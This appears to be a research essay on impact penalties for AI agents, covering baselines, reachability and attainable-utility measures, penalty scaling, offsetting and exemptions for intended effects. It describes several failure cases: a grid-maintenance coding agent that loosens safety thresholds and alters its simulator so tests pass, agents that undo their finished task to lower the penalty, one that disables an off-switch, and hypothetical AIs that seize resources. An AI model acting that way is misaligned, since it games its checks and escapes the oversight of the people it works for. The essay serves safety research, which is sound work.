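# Exempting intended effects from an impact penalty, and the errors this carries over from the task specification

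## Impact penalties as a safeguard against a wrong objective

An impact penalty is an amount that the designer of an AI agent subtracts from the agent's score when the agent changes the world. It is meant as a safeguard, because an agent that disturbs little should do little harm even if its objective is badly written. The standard form of the idea comes from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015). Most of the later work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

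Such an agent works from a specified objective, û, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent can pick the plan with the highest expected total. The intended objective, u*, is what the designer actually wanted. The designer cannot give the agent u* directly, so they write down û and hope that the two agree.

The specified objective, û, often omits things the designer cares about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If û rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. This would not be a malfunction, because the designer cared about the vase but left it out of û. A penalty for broken vases would fix this case, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing every such disruption may not be feasible.

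A misspecification is any difference between û and u* that changes which plan is best. (If û merely counts everything double, no harm is done.) An objective can be misspecified because it leaves something out, or because it includes the right thing but measures it wrongly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. This lowers the outage count but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch any one such failure after they find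 it. However, there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. An impact penalty is appealing because it doesn't require such a list.

### The penalised objective

With a penalty added, the agent maximises

U = û − μR

where R is the impact penalty, a number that grows with the agent's effect on the world, and μ is the penalty scale, which sets how heavily impact counts against û. Some papers write λ or β for μ. The form is still in use: Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a version of it to language-model agents, subtracting a scaled measure of deviation from a cautious default action.

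The penalty R has two components, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats as separate design choices. The baseline is the state of the world against which the agent's effects count as changes. The deviation measure is how far the actual state is from that baseline.

The obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started. But the world also changes without the agent's help. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Measured against the starting state, an eaten dish is an irreversible change, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. Two other baselines avoid this:

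- The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise version of the inaction baseline because an agent compared with a world in which it never acted can gain by undoing its own finished work. Armstrong and Levinstein had used a similar baseline, the world in which the AI is never switched on. To make that world a real possibility, they suggested sending the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which would have a tiny chance of blocking it.

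The proposals differ a good deal in how they measure deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein considered describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest gap, over all combinations of values, between the probability of that combination with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. An agent taking over the world would have trouble keeping all of these variables at the values they would otherwise have had.

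Later measures look at what remains possible. The relative reachability of Krakovna and colleagues goes through every state s and asks how easily the agent could get there from where it is, compared with the baseline:

d = average over all s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

Here reach(x, s) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the agent can get from x to s faster or more reliably. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable. A cruder measure based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so breaking more vases adds no penalty.

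Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each one it takes Q(s, a), the best total that the agent could still collect on that function after taking action a in state s, and compares this with the total after doing nothing:

penalty = sum over the auxiliary functions of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

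This penalty uses the absolute value of the change in the agent's ability, so it penalizes gains as well as losses. Gains matter because an agent that hides in the factory to avoid being switched off becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and its designers can no longer correct it.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the penalty's scale, μ. Suppose the box-moving robot earns 10 by going straight through the vase and 9 by going round it. Moving the box counts as 1 unit of impact and breaking the vase as 5. The straight route is then worth 10 − 6μ, the detour 9 − μ, and standing still 0. The robot breaks the vase if μ is below 0.2, goes round it if μ is between 0.2 and 9, and does nothing if μ is above 9. A wide range of μ therefore produces the detour, but the size of that range depends on how much impact the task itself involves. If moving the box counted as 45 units,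 the routes would be worth 10 − 50μ and 9 − 45μ, and no value of μ would make the detour the single best plan. The robot would go through the vase below 0.2 and stand still above it.

Armstrong and Levinstein considered this danger when they discussed starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the agent did something useful. They wrote that a designer might take a million steps through the range in which the agent does nothing, then jump over the safe range into the dangerous one with the next step. They also wanted û to have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach, so that the agent could never justify an enormous R by an even larger gain on the task.

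The experiments of Turner and colleagues clearly illustrate the upper limit on μ. Their agents earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell in a small grid, which also ended the episode. After that, the agent can collect nothing more on any auxiliary function, so the penalty, which they divide by the total attainable through inaction, is exactly 1. Reaching the goal is therefore worth 1 − μ, and with μ above 1 the agent never reached it.

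### What to achieve and what to leave alone

An impact penalty discourages change in general, with no information about which changes are bad. The usual explanation of how it could still help when the objective is wrong starts by dividing the true reward into two parts. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes a task part, which covers what the agent should achieve, from an environment part, which covers how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task. For the box-moving robot, the arrival of the box belongs to the task part and the vase to the environment part.

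They hold that designers are more likely to get the environment part wrong. Someone building an agent to solve a particular problem has thought about that problem and can anticipate most of what bears directly on it. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. This resembles the frame problem of classical AI, in which a description of an action must specify what stays the same as well as what changes. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) add, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, that people forget these preferences in particular because the world already satisfies them, just as someone in a room full of unbroken vases doesn't think to ask for the vases to be unbroken.

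An impact penalty is plausible because people have long arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The present state of the world therefore contains a lot of information about what they like, and a change made without regard to their wishes is more likely to make things worse than better. On this view, a penalty on large changes is what Lindner and colleagues call a coarse approximation of the environment part of the objective. The designer does not have to list everything to leave alone, because "leave things roughly as they are" covers most of it.

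This seems right, but it is an argument about averages. It applies best to changes that nobody chose for their own sake, like the broken vase, and is much weaker for changes requested by the designer, who asks for them because the present state is not good enough in that respect.

Comparing the two parts also does not show that the task part is correct. The grid agent is a counterexample because its designer made the error in specifying the task, which is supposed to be the easy part. The task was to keep the power on, and the designer tried to specify it by counting outages.

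### Two jobs for the same penalty

Researchers have in fact asked the penalty to do two different jobs, and they don't always separate them.

One job of the penalty R is to stand in for terms missing from the objective û. In this case, the designer has specified the task correctly but included too little about the surroundings, as in the vase example. Theory suggests that such gaps are serious even when everything in û is correct. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward refers to only some of them. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising the incomplete reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Rewards that refer to the full state can do better, and so can rewards that the person updates over time. An impact penalty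 can be seen as an easy way to refer to the rest of the state, though without information about which direction of change is good.

The other purpose of an impact penalty is to limit the damage when the objective itself is wrong. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an AI that would not modify the world extensively "even if it is given a simple or dangerous goal". In one of their examples, a very powerful AI is told to make paperclips. If it took the instruction at face value, it would seize the Earth's resources for paperclip production and then start on the other planets. The paperclips themselves would be a problem, as well as the side effects of making them, because nobody wanted that many. They hoped that with the penalty, the AI would make a few more paperclips and otherwise take no disruptive action.

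Turner and colleagues give the clearest rationale for using an impact penalty to limit damage. They treat specifying an objective as a repeated game: the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct the errors they see. A factory robot with a faulty reward may go to the wrong place, which is tolerable, but if it breaks expensive equipment, correcting the reward will not repair the damage. The penalty is meant to keep the correct objective achievable until the designers have specified it, and they suggest that μ can, loosely speaking, express how wrong the designer believes the current reward might be.

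Their experiments, however, mostly test whether the penalty can fill gaps in an otherwise correct objective. In a typical test, the agent received 1 for reaching the goal, and the experimenters deducted 2 from a score hidden from the agent if it had wedged a crate in a corner or bumped into a person on the way. The reward specified the right goal but had no term for these side effects. Penalties built from as few as five randomly generated auxiliary functions worked well in this setting, which is striking because the method needed no description of what counts as a side effect. But these results don't show what the agent would do with a wrong goal. In the test that comes closest, the agent must disable an off-switch to reach the goal before being shut down, so the best available outcome is to leave the task unfinished. The version of the method that learns without a model of its environment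 failed this test. Its penalty compares acting with not acting over a single step, so it undercounts effects that arrive later.

The difference between the jobs matters as soon as the agent has real work to do. Suppose a robot paints vases, and û rewards red ones although the designer wanted blue. A penalty on all change penalizes every coat of paint, as well as any shelf the robot knocks over. If μ is high enough, the robot will paint few vases or none before somebody notices the wrong colour. But the penalty will limit its painting just as much when the colour is right. To get useful work out of the robot, the designer needs an exemption, a rule that removes the intended effects from R and keeps the penalty on side effects.

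For gap-filling, exempting intended effects seems purely beneficial, because the paint was wanted and the effect on the shelf is still penalized. The benefit is less clear for damage-limiting. The penalty on the paint was what restrained the robot when the colour was wrong, and the most readily available description of the intended effects is û, which specifies red. If designers must specify which effects they intend, does the penalty still protect them against an objective that is wrong about those effects?

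## Why a penalty on all change blocks useful work

One answer is to exempt nothing and penalize the robot for its paint as well as for the shelf. Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain why this is unsatisfactory. Without a penalty, an agent that walks from one point to another as fast as it can will break a vase in the shortest path, and an agent that makes an omelette will break some eggs. Neither can reverse what it has done. But the walking agent could spare the vase by arriving slightly later, whereas nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible acts would save the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however large the reward for making it.

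In *AI Safety*, a shorter account of the same research, Krakovna (2018) defines a side effect as a disruption "unnecessary for achieving" the agent's objective. By this definition, a broken egg is a side effect for a robot that carries boxes but not for one that cooks. Red paint is also not a side effect if û rewards red vases, even though the designer wanted blue ones.

Breaking eggs is only a means to making an omelette. A penalty on all change also applies to a task's intended results, such as the omelette itself, and penalizing those results can have worse effects than stopping the agent from working.

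### Undoing the results of the task

Suppose someone asks an AI to cure cancer with as little impact on the world as possible. After the cure, fewer people die each year than would have died without the AI, and this difference increases R. The AI could reduce R by killing enough people to keep the death rate constant. This is an example of offsetting, which means cancelling an effect to return the world towards the baseline.

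This thought experiment depends on a crude measure of impact. A measure that tracked individual people would count the killings as further changes, but it wouldn't help much, because the world closest to the baseline would then be one in which the patients the AI cured die anyway, at about the time the cancer would have killed them.

Krakovna and colleagues built a much smaller version of the problem, in which they could watch an agent do this. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the inaction baseline. The agent can avoid the penalty for that deviation by collecting the reward, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

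They trained agents by Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each state. Training took 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration, and the results are averages over 20 runs. They combined each of three baselines (the starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with each of three measures of deviation: relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, which depends only on how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. Some versions counted only losses of reachability or attainable utility, and others counted any change. In discounted versions, a state that takes longer to reach counts as partly lost, while in undiscounted versions only whether it can be reached matters.

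An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 means that the vase stayed safe and 0 means that the agent put it back. The penalized agents behaved as follows:

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | vase safe | put back | vase safe |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | vase safe | vase safe | vase safe |
| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | vase safe | put back | vase safe |
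| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | vase safe | vase safe | vase safe |
| Relative reachability, any change | vase safe | put back | vase safe |
| Attainable utility, losses only, discounted | vase safe | mixed | vase safe |
| Attainable utility, any change, discounted | vase safe | put back | vase safe |

In most versions with an inaction baseline, then, adding a safety penalty made a well-behaved agent break the vase. The undiscounted exceptions occur because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so a measure that counts only permanent losses doesn't penalize it and the agent has nothing to offset. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the mixed result arose because training had not converged. The starting state looks like a good baseline here because the vase began intact, but it also gave agents a reason to take the sushi away from the customer.

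An example with invented numbers shows why the agent puts the vase back. Suppose it loses μ for every step on which the world differs from the baseline. If it keeps the vase safe for the remaining 19 steps, it ends with 50 − 19μ. If it puts the vase back quickly, it might lose μ on only 3 steps and end with 50 − 3μ. The second total is higher for every μ above zero, although lowering μ shrinks the difference, because the agent has already collected the 50 and û does not favour an intact vase over a broken one.

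Lindner and colleagues trace offsetting to a gap in the reward. A designer usually rewards the states that signal completion, such as the vase being off the belt. But people want the task done because of its consequences, such as the vase surviving, and in all but simple tasks no designer can reward every one. The consequences left out get a reward of zero, which the penalty then makes negative.

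This diagnosis applies to well-meant objectives as much as to careless ones. Someone who rewards an AI for finding a cancer cure has probably identified the right task, but has not also rewarded each later year of each patient's life, the grandchildren those patients meet, and so on.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to offset, as the last column of the table shows. It penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, so reversing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. But some offsetting is useful. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty that includes predicted effects penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the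 door afterward. The broken vase is then part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

Lindner and colleagues generalize from this case. Offsetting is desirable when it cancels something the agent did on the way to the task, like opening the door, and undesirable when it cancels a consequence of the finished task, like the survival of the vase on the belt. Neither baseline separates the two. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Telling them apart takes information about what the task was for, which is the information that a penalty on all change was supposed to do without. (One proposal is to keep the inaction baseline and have û reward every state in which the task stays done.)

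The stepwise baseline still penalizes the agent for breaking the eggs or painting the vase, and the designer still has to make sure that this penalty doesn't stop the agent from acting.

### Tuning the scale instead

Perhaps the designer could choose a value of μ low enough to allow the task and high enough to discourage the damage, without specifying which effects are intended and which are damage.

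How much room there is for such a value depends on the size of the task. Let T be the impact of moving the box in the earlier example, where the robot earned 10 by going through the vase and 9 by going round it, and the broken vase counted as 5 units. The detour is then the best plan when

0.2 < μ < 9/T

The lower limit depends only on the side effect and on what the robot gains by causing it. The upper limit falls as the task gets bigger, and the range between them disappears at T = 45. If T were a million, μ would have to stay below 0.000009 for the agent to do anything. A penalty that small would deter a shortcut worth one extra point only if the shortcut's side effects came to more than about 111,000 units. Without an exemption, the more an agent's task requires it to change, the more incidental damage the penalty has to allow.

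As the useful range of μ narrows, a designer who lowers μ step by step is more likely to skip it, so that the agent goes straight from inaction to dangerous action, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared. The designer has little idea what the right value is, or therefore how large the steps should be. The agent's behaviour also changes abruptly as μ falls, because it follows one plan until another becomes better and then switches. Lindner and colleagues add that any fixed step size can skip the useful range, and that other common ways of tuning such a parameter have the same problem.

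Armstrong and Levinstein thought the central failure of this approach was that a useful range of μ may not exist. Once people can tell that the AI has acted, a low impact might be impossible, because they might report and discuss the mere fact that it acted, and this might affect economic policy, philosophy or the future development of AI. If the AI can predict these effects, they count towards R. It can then only do nothing or have a large impact, and a μ low enough to allow a harmless action with a large impact gives little protection against a harmful one.

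A penalty on all change becomes more restrictive as an agent gets better at predicting the effects of its actions. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, where small disturbances grow into large ones, an agent that predicts consequences in detail will find that even ordinary actions such as moving about have large effects. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor remedy, since it needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

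The best reply to the problem of overshooting is TurnTrout's *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020). (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*.) He asks when a designer who gradually lowers μ can be sure of reaching a reasonable plan before a catastrophic one. Suppose that û runs from 0 to 1, that every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan worth considering, and that the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in û. Then, after a reasonable plan first becomes optimal, μ has to fall by at least a further factor of three before a catastrophic plan can become optimal. A designer who halved μ each time could not skip over that range. The result doesn't give a starting value for μ, because the range is relative, and TurnTrout suggests taking the impact of making one paperclip as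 the unit.

This is a real answer to the worry about a million steps followed by a disaster. But the assumption about impact carries most of the weight, and a penalty with no exemption makes that assumption hard to satisfy. A careful cure for cancer and a reckless one both include the impact of curing cancer. For the reckless plan to have ten times the impact of the careful one, its side effects would have to be about nine times as large as the cure itself. That may hold for an AI that makes one paperclip and could otherwise seize the Earth. It is much less plausible for an AI with a large and legitimate job. (The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so a designer might be lucky without it.)

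Even a wide range of μ doesn't help if the penalty counts the worse plan as the smaller change. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded in proportion to its output. The penalty is the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. Several reactions make the same product, and some release harmless waste such as oxygen while others release poisons. If the most efficient reaction gives off a small mass of mostly toxic waste, the AI will choose it over a reaction that gives off a larger mass of oxygen. At a high μ the plant stands idle, at a lower μ it may release poison, and no μ makes the AI prefer the harmless reaction.

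### What other fields have found

Weighted penalties are common in machine learning, and engineers have trouble setting them in other applications too. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One of their examples is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) below some limit. The solution is the x at which sin(x) just meets the limit, but minimizing cos(x) + c·sin(x) never gives that value. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2 regardless of the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin(x) is zero, and if c is exactly 1, the two extremes tie.

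The geometry is the same as for the box-moving robot. If each plan is a point on a graph of reward against impact, a plan can score higher than all others under a fixed μ only if its point lies above the straight line joining the alternatives on either side. When moving the box counts as 45 units, the detour lies exactly on the line between standing still and breaking the vase, so at best it ties with them.

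Even where suitable values exist, they can be scarce. *Constrained Flow Optimization via Sequential Fine Tuning for Molecular Design* (2026) reports a test of 18 penalty weights, spread over 13 orders of magnitude, on a model that designs molecules. Only two satisfied the constraint and also matched the reward of a method that adjusts the weight as it goes. This is an analogy from another field, not direct evidence about impact. A chemist who chooses a bad weight can discard some molecules and run the program again, but someone tuning the μ of a powerful agent may discover that the value was too low only after the agent has acted.

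Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit directly and optimizing within it. That would allow the detour, since a limit of 45 units lets the robot move the box but not also break the vase. But the designer must know in advance how much change the task needs, and the limit doesn't specify what the change is for. If the designer sets the limit high enough for a cancer cure and the AI finds a cure that needs less, the AI can use the remainder for anything else that raises û.

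### The exemption already in the formula

Krakovna and colleagues did not think that their penalty would forbid omelettes. In their account, the formula û − μR itself distinguishes intended effects from side effects. The reward for an omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase are not worth the penalty for breaking it. So even a penalty with no explicit exemption contains an implicit one. The agent will cause an additional effect whenever

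gain in û > μ × added impact

This works in both examples and needs no list of permitted effects. But the test compares the size of the reward with the size of the penalty, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the effect. Breaking the eggs passes because the designer assigned a high reward to omelettes, and breaking the vase would also pass if the designer assigned a high enough reward to speed.

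The absolute size of û matters only once a penalty is added, because doubling û then has the same effect as halving μ. For the box-moving robot with μ at 0.3 and the box at 1 unit of impact, the detour is worth 8.7 and the route through the vase 8.2, so the robot takes the detour. If the rewards double to 18 and 20, the detour is worth 17.7 and the route through the vase 18.2, so the robot breaks the vase.

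Armstrong and Levinstein recommended an upper bound on û, which limits the impact the agent will accept. If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent will never accept an impact greater than the maximum of û divided by μ. This ceiling is useful, but it has to be higher than the task's impact, or the agent will not do the task. For a task with a large impact, it therefore also permits a large amount of anything else that û rewards.

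Designers could try to correct for the size of û when they choose μ, but the choice then also depends on the task. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues set the weight on side effects to the highest value that still lets the agent complete its current task. In the belt experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best on a hidden score that represented the designer's true preferences. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but it gives more help than a designer would have in practice, because anyone who could write down that score would give it to the agent as its objective.

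The implicit exemption can also lapse. *Low impact agency (2023)*, a review of the field, describes an agent that has already taken an impactful action because another incentive outweighed the requirement of low impact. Under the inaction baseline, the agent then has an incentive to reverse the action as far as possible, whatever harm the reversal does. This happened with the vase on the belt. The 50 points outweighed the penalty for lifting it off, but once the agent had them, it could gain no more û by leaving the vase where it was safe.

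## Ways to exempt the intended effects and what each takes from the task

An explicit exemption removes chosen effects from R before the agent weighs R against û. Suppose the penalty on the box-moving robot leaves out the T units of impact from moving the box. The detour round the vase is then worth 9, the straight route 10 − 5μ and standing still 0, so the robot takes the detour at every μ above 0.2. T no longer affects the choice, and the designer can set μ as high as they like without stopping the robot from moving the box.

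To get this benefit, the designer needs a penalty that distinguishes the moved box from the broken vase. Armstrong and Levinstein thought that nobody could define in advance all the bad effects an AI might have, but that designers are on "much firmer grounds" when they define the good effect they want. There are at least five ways to put that definition into the penalty, and they take very different amounts of it from û.

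### Comparing worlds that share an outcome

The penalty of Armstrong and Levinstein compares the probable state of the world with the AI on and with the AI off. A useful message from the AI makes the two differ, since the message itself shows that the AI is on, and people who act on it change other things. Their simplest exemption compares only worlds in which the same message went out:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

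Here X is the event that the AI comes on, ¬X the event that it stays off, O the content of the message, and V_w the values of the chosen variables in world w. The comparison requires O to have some chance of appearing with the AI off, so the designer installs a backup that sends a random message in that case. The effects of people reading O then occur on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. If the AI also copies itself onto other computers, that occurs on only one side and is included in R.

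Exempting a channel takes very little from the task, because the designer names only the channel, not a result. But the exemption covers every consequence of the message, and û determines what the AI writes in it. Armstrong and Levinstein say that O can still be very dangerous. Their method blocks the AI's other routes of influence and confines the risk to the output.

A narrower exemption conditions on the result. Suppose the backup is a person, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages, so that a coherent message no longer reveals that the AI is on. Without any exemption, the AI would get the lowest R by imitating the backup perfectly, and its advice would be no better than the backup's. So Armstrong and Levinstein replace O in the formula with an announcement, A. In their example, the owners want stock-market advice, and if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they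 announce that the advice was good:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A)|

The world in which the AI makes the owners rich now has to resemble the world in which random advice happened to make them rich. A cleaner version of the example has a thousand stocks. The AI recommends one of them, or if the AI is off, a random draw picks one, and A is the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others. Then P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000. An AI that forecasts well might raise the probability of A to nearly 1, and this increase adds nothing to the penalty because both sides of the comparison already assume A. Armstrong and Levinstein call such an AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely something that could have happened anyway.

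The same example shows what R still counts. Let p_i be the chance, with the AI off, that stock i does best. The random draw picks stock i one time in a thousand whatever the market does, so

P(i does best | ¬X, A) = (p_i × 1/1000) / (1/1000) = p_i

Conditioning on A therefore leaves the market as it would have been, except that the owners hold the winning stock. An AI that reliably forecasts the winner matches this distribution, but one that picks an obscure company and manipulates the market until that company's shares win does not, so it is penalized.

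Armstrong and Levinstein argue that A is acceptable even though it is only a rough measure of success. Telling the AI to ensure A would be very dangerous, they write, because A is only loosely connected with the true goal. Their method uses A only to select the AI-off worlds for the comparison. Those worlds have no AI to exploit the gap between the announcement and real success, so A is a safe measure there, and the low-impact requirement extends this safety to worlds with the AI on.

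This argument works for the thousand stocks, but it depends on how often people announce success by mistake. Let s be the chance of a real success with the AI off and f the chance of a mistaken announcement. The share of announcements that are mistaken is f/(s + f). With s at 1/1000 and f at 1/100,000, about 1% are mistaken, so the world with the AI on has to resemble one where the success is real. If f is also 1/1000, half are mistaken, and an AI looks normal even if its advice fools the owners half the time.

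A cancer cure is a much worse case. A random message has almost no chance of containing one, so in nearly every AI-off world where a cure is announced, the announcement is an error or a fraud, and patients go on dying. R would be higher for a real cure than for a false announcement. Using a human researcher as the backup would help only if the researcher had a realistic chance of finding the cure. Armstrong and Levinstein require that P(A | ¬X) not be too low, but s has to be high enough, and frequent mistaken announcements raise P(A | ¬X) without raising s.

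The formula also leaves the AI unconstrained in worlds without the announcement. R can be zero for a plan that has a 50% chance of leading to A and an ordinary year, and a 50% chance of causing serious damage without an announcement. The designer could fix this by adding the same comparison for worlds in which A does not happen.

It also matters that A and û are separate. If û rewards the AI for the size of the owners' fortune, and the owners announce A whenever that fortune has grown tenfold, then û in effect rewards the AI for bringing A about. The comparison still gives some protection, because fraud leaves traces, such as lawsuits and falsified accounts, that honest luck doesn't. So a rough A is tolerable mainly because R restricts how the AI can bring it about.

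Conditioning on A effectively moves the baseline to a world in which the task has already succeeded. Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, considers defining such a baseline directly, for instance as a world with no cancer and no terrible side effects. An AI can always reach a do-nothing baseline by doing nothing, but it may be unable to get close to a world without cancer. It then has to choose between different ways of falling short, and people might not like its choice. Armstrong imagines an AI that takes control of everyone's brains. A few variables, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, then differ from the baseline, but the AI can direct all human behaviour so that everything else matches it.

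For a task as large as deflecting an asteroid, Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs and conditioning each one's impact penalty on the other being off. One AI computes the x-coordinate for aiming a laser, and the other computes the y-coordinate. In the worlds each penalty covers, the laser misses because the other coordinate is missing, so giving the correct answer has a low impact. The designer then turns both AIs on, and the laser hits. The exemption comes from the designer dividing the task so that neither half achieves anything alone.

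The arrangement fails if the AIs are robots that can move around and see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI learn general rules for low impact in worlds where the other is off, then apply them when both are on. But the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" is also low impact in the worlds where the AI learns it. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such artificial rules.

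### Following the consequences of the finished task

Conditioning on A only works if the task could have succeeded by luck. A designer could instead exempt whatever the finished task causes.

In a standard example, someone asks an AI to paint every car pink and otherwise change as little as possible. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the AI should not blur their vision to prevent this. The obvious patch is to exempt all further effects of completing the task. But the AI could paint the cars with pink nanomachines that keep replicating after the last car is pink. The patch would also exempt whatever they consumed, because that too would be a further effect of having painted the cars.

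Lindner and colleagues give a more precise version using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If the task is to reach a goal state, its consequences are the causal children of that state, the nodes its arrows point to. The agent must not interfere with these, but it may offset its effects elsewhere in the graph. In the conveyor-belt environment, the goal state is that the vase is off the belt and its child is the intact vase, so the agent leaves the vase alone. On the trip to the shop, the open door is a cause of reaching the goal, not a consequence, so the agent still has a reason to close it. Neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise baseline gives the right answer in both cases, but this method does.

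A ban on interference is stronger than an exemption. Leaving the intact vase out of R removes the agent's reason to put it back on the belt, but it also makes the agent indifferent to the vase. If the agent could then gain a little û by breaking it, the ban would prevent that but R would not.

The graph solves the nanomachine problem only if it is detailed enough. If a single node stands for "the car is covered in this paint", the replication is a child of the goal and is therefore exempt. If the graph has separate nodes for the kind of paint and the colour of the car, the kind of paint causes both the pink colour and the replication. The replication is then not a consequence of the goal, and the penalty counts it. The exemption therefore depends on how someone has drawn the graph as well as on the goal state that û supplies.

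A similar difficulty arises in deciding how far to follow the arrows. In the usual terminology, children are only direct effects. A cancer cure lowers the number of deaths, which raises the population, which raises the demand for housing. If the exemption stops at direct effects, the AI still has a reason to cancel the rise in population. If it extends to indirect effects, it soon covers a large part of what happens in the world, including anything the AI can arrange to follow from the completed task. For example, the AI could connect a device that starts when the last car turns pink. To prevent this, the designer would have to fix the graph before the AI acts, so that links added by the AI don't count.

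Lindner and colleagues leave open what to do when a task has no goal state and reward accumulates as the agent works. Many useful tasks, such as running a chemical plant or maintaining an energy grid, never finish, so there is no goal node from which to trace the consequences. Lindner and colleagues suggest that causal influence diagrams, which add decisions and payoffs to a causal graph, might provide a framework for such tasks.

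### Making the reward cover the task's effects

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) changes û but leaves the penalty's treatment of intended effects as it is. She wants to keep the inaction baseline because, as with the open door, offsetting is sometimes essential. For instance, an agent that has accelerated down a straight road may have to brake for a pedestrian at a red light.

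Her remedy for the harmful kind of offsetting, in which the agent undoes the task, is to reward every state in which the task stays done. The agent at the conveyor belt would receive 1 at each step while the vase is off the belt, and 0 otherwise. Suppose again that it loses μ for every step on which the world differs from the baseline. Keeping the vase safe for 19 steps now earns 19(1 − μ), and putting it back after 3 steps earns 3(1 − μ). The agent therefore keeps the vase safe whenever μ is below 1, and never picks it up when μ is above 1. With a single reward of 50, putting the vase back was better at every μ above zero.

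This construction removes nothing from the penalty R. The agent is still penalized for the intact vase, but û compensates it for as long as the vase stays intact, so the exemption comes entirely from û. Vika thinks relying on û is reasonable because a designer can be expected to describe what the agent should do, even without being able to list everything it should not do. She acknowledges that the proposal assumes a well-specified task reward.

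If such a reward is not feasible, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. From then on, the penalty compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had stopped acting at that moment. After the agent is rewarded for lifting the vase off the belt, doing nothing would leave the vase off, so putting it back counts as a change.

This version uses only the timing of the reward. When a reward arrives, everything the agent has done so far goes into the new baseline, wanted or not. To catch delayed damage, Vika has the penalty include a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing more, made at each restart and at the end of the episode. Otherwise an agent that reached the shop before the wind reached the vase would escape the penalty for leaving the door open. She also assumes that rewards are sparse, because each one restarts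 the baseline. Designers often add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn, and if these came at every step, the result would be the stepwise baseline again.

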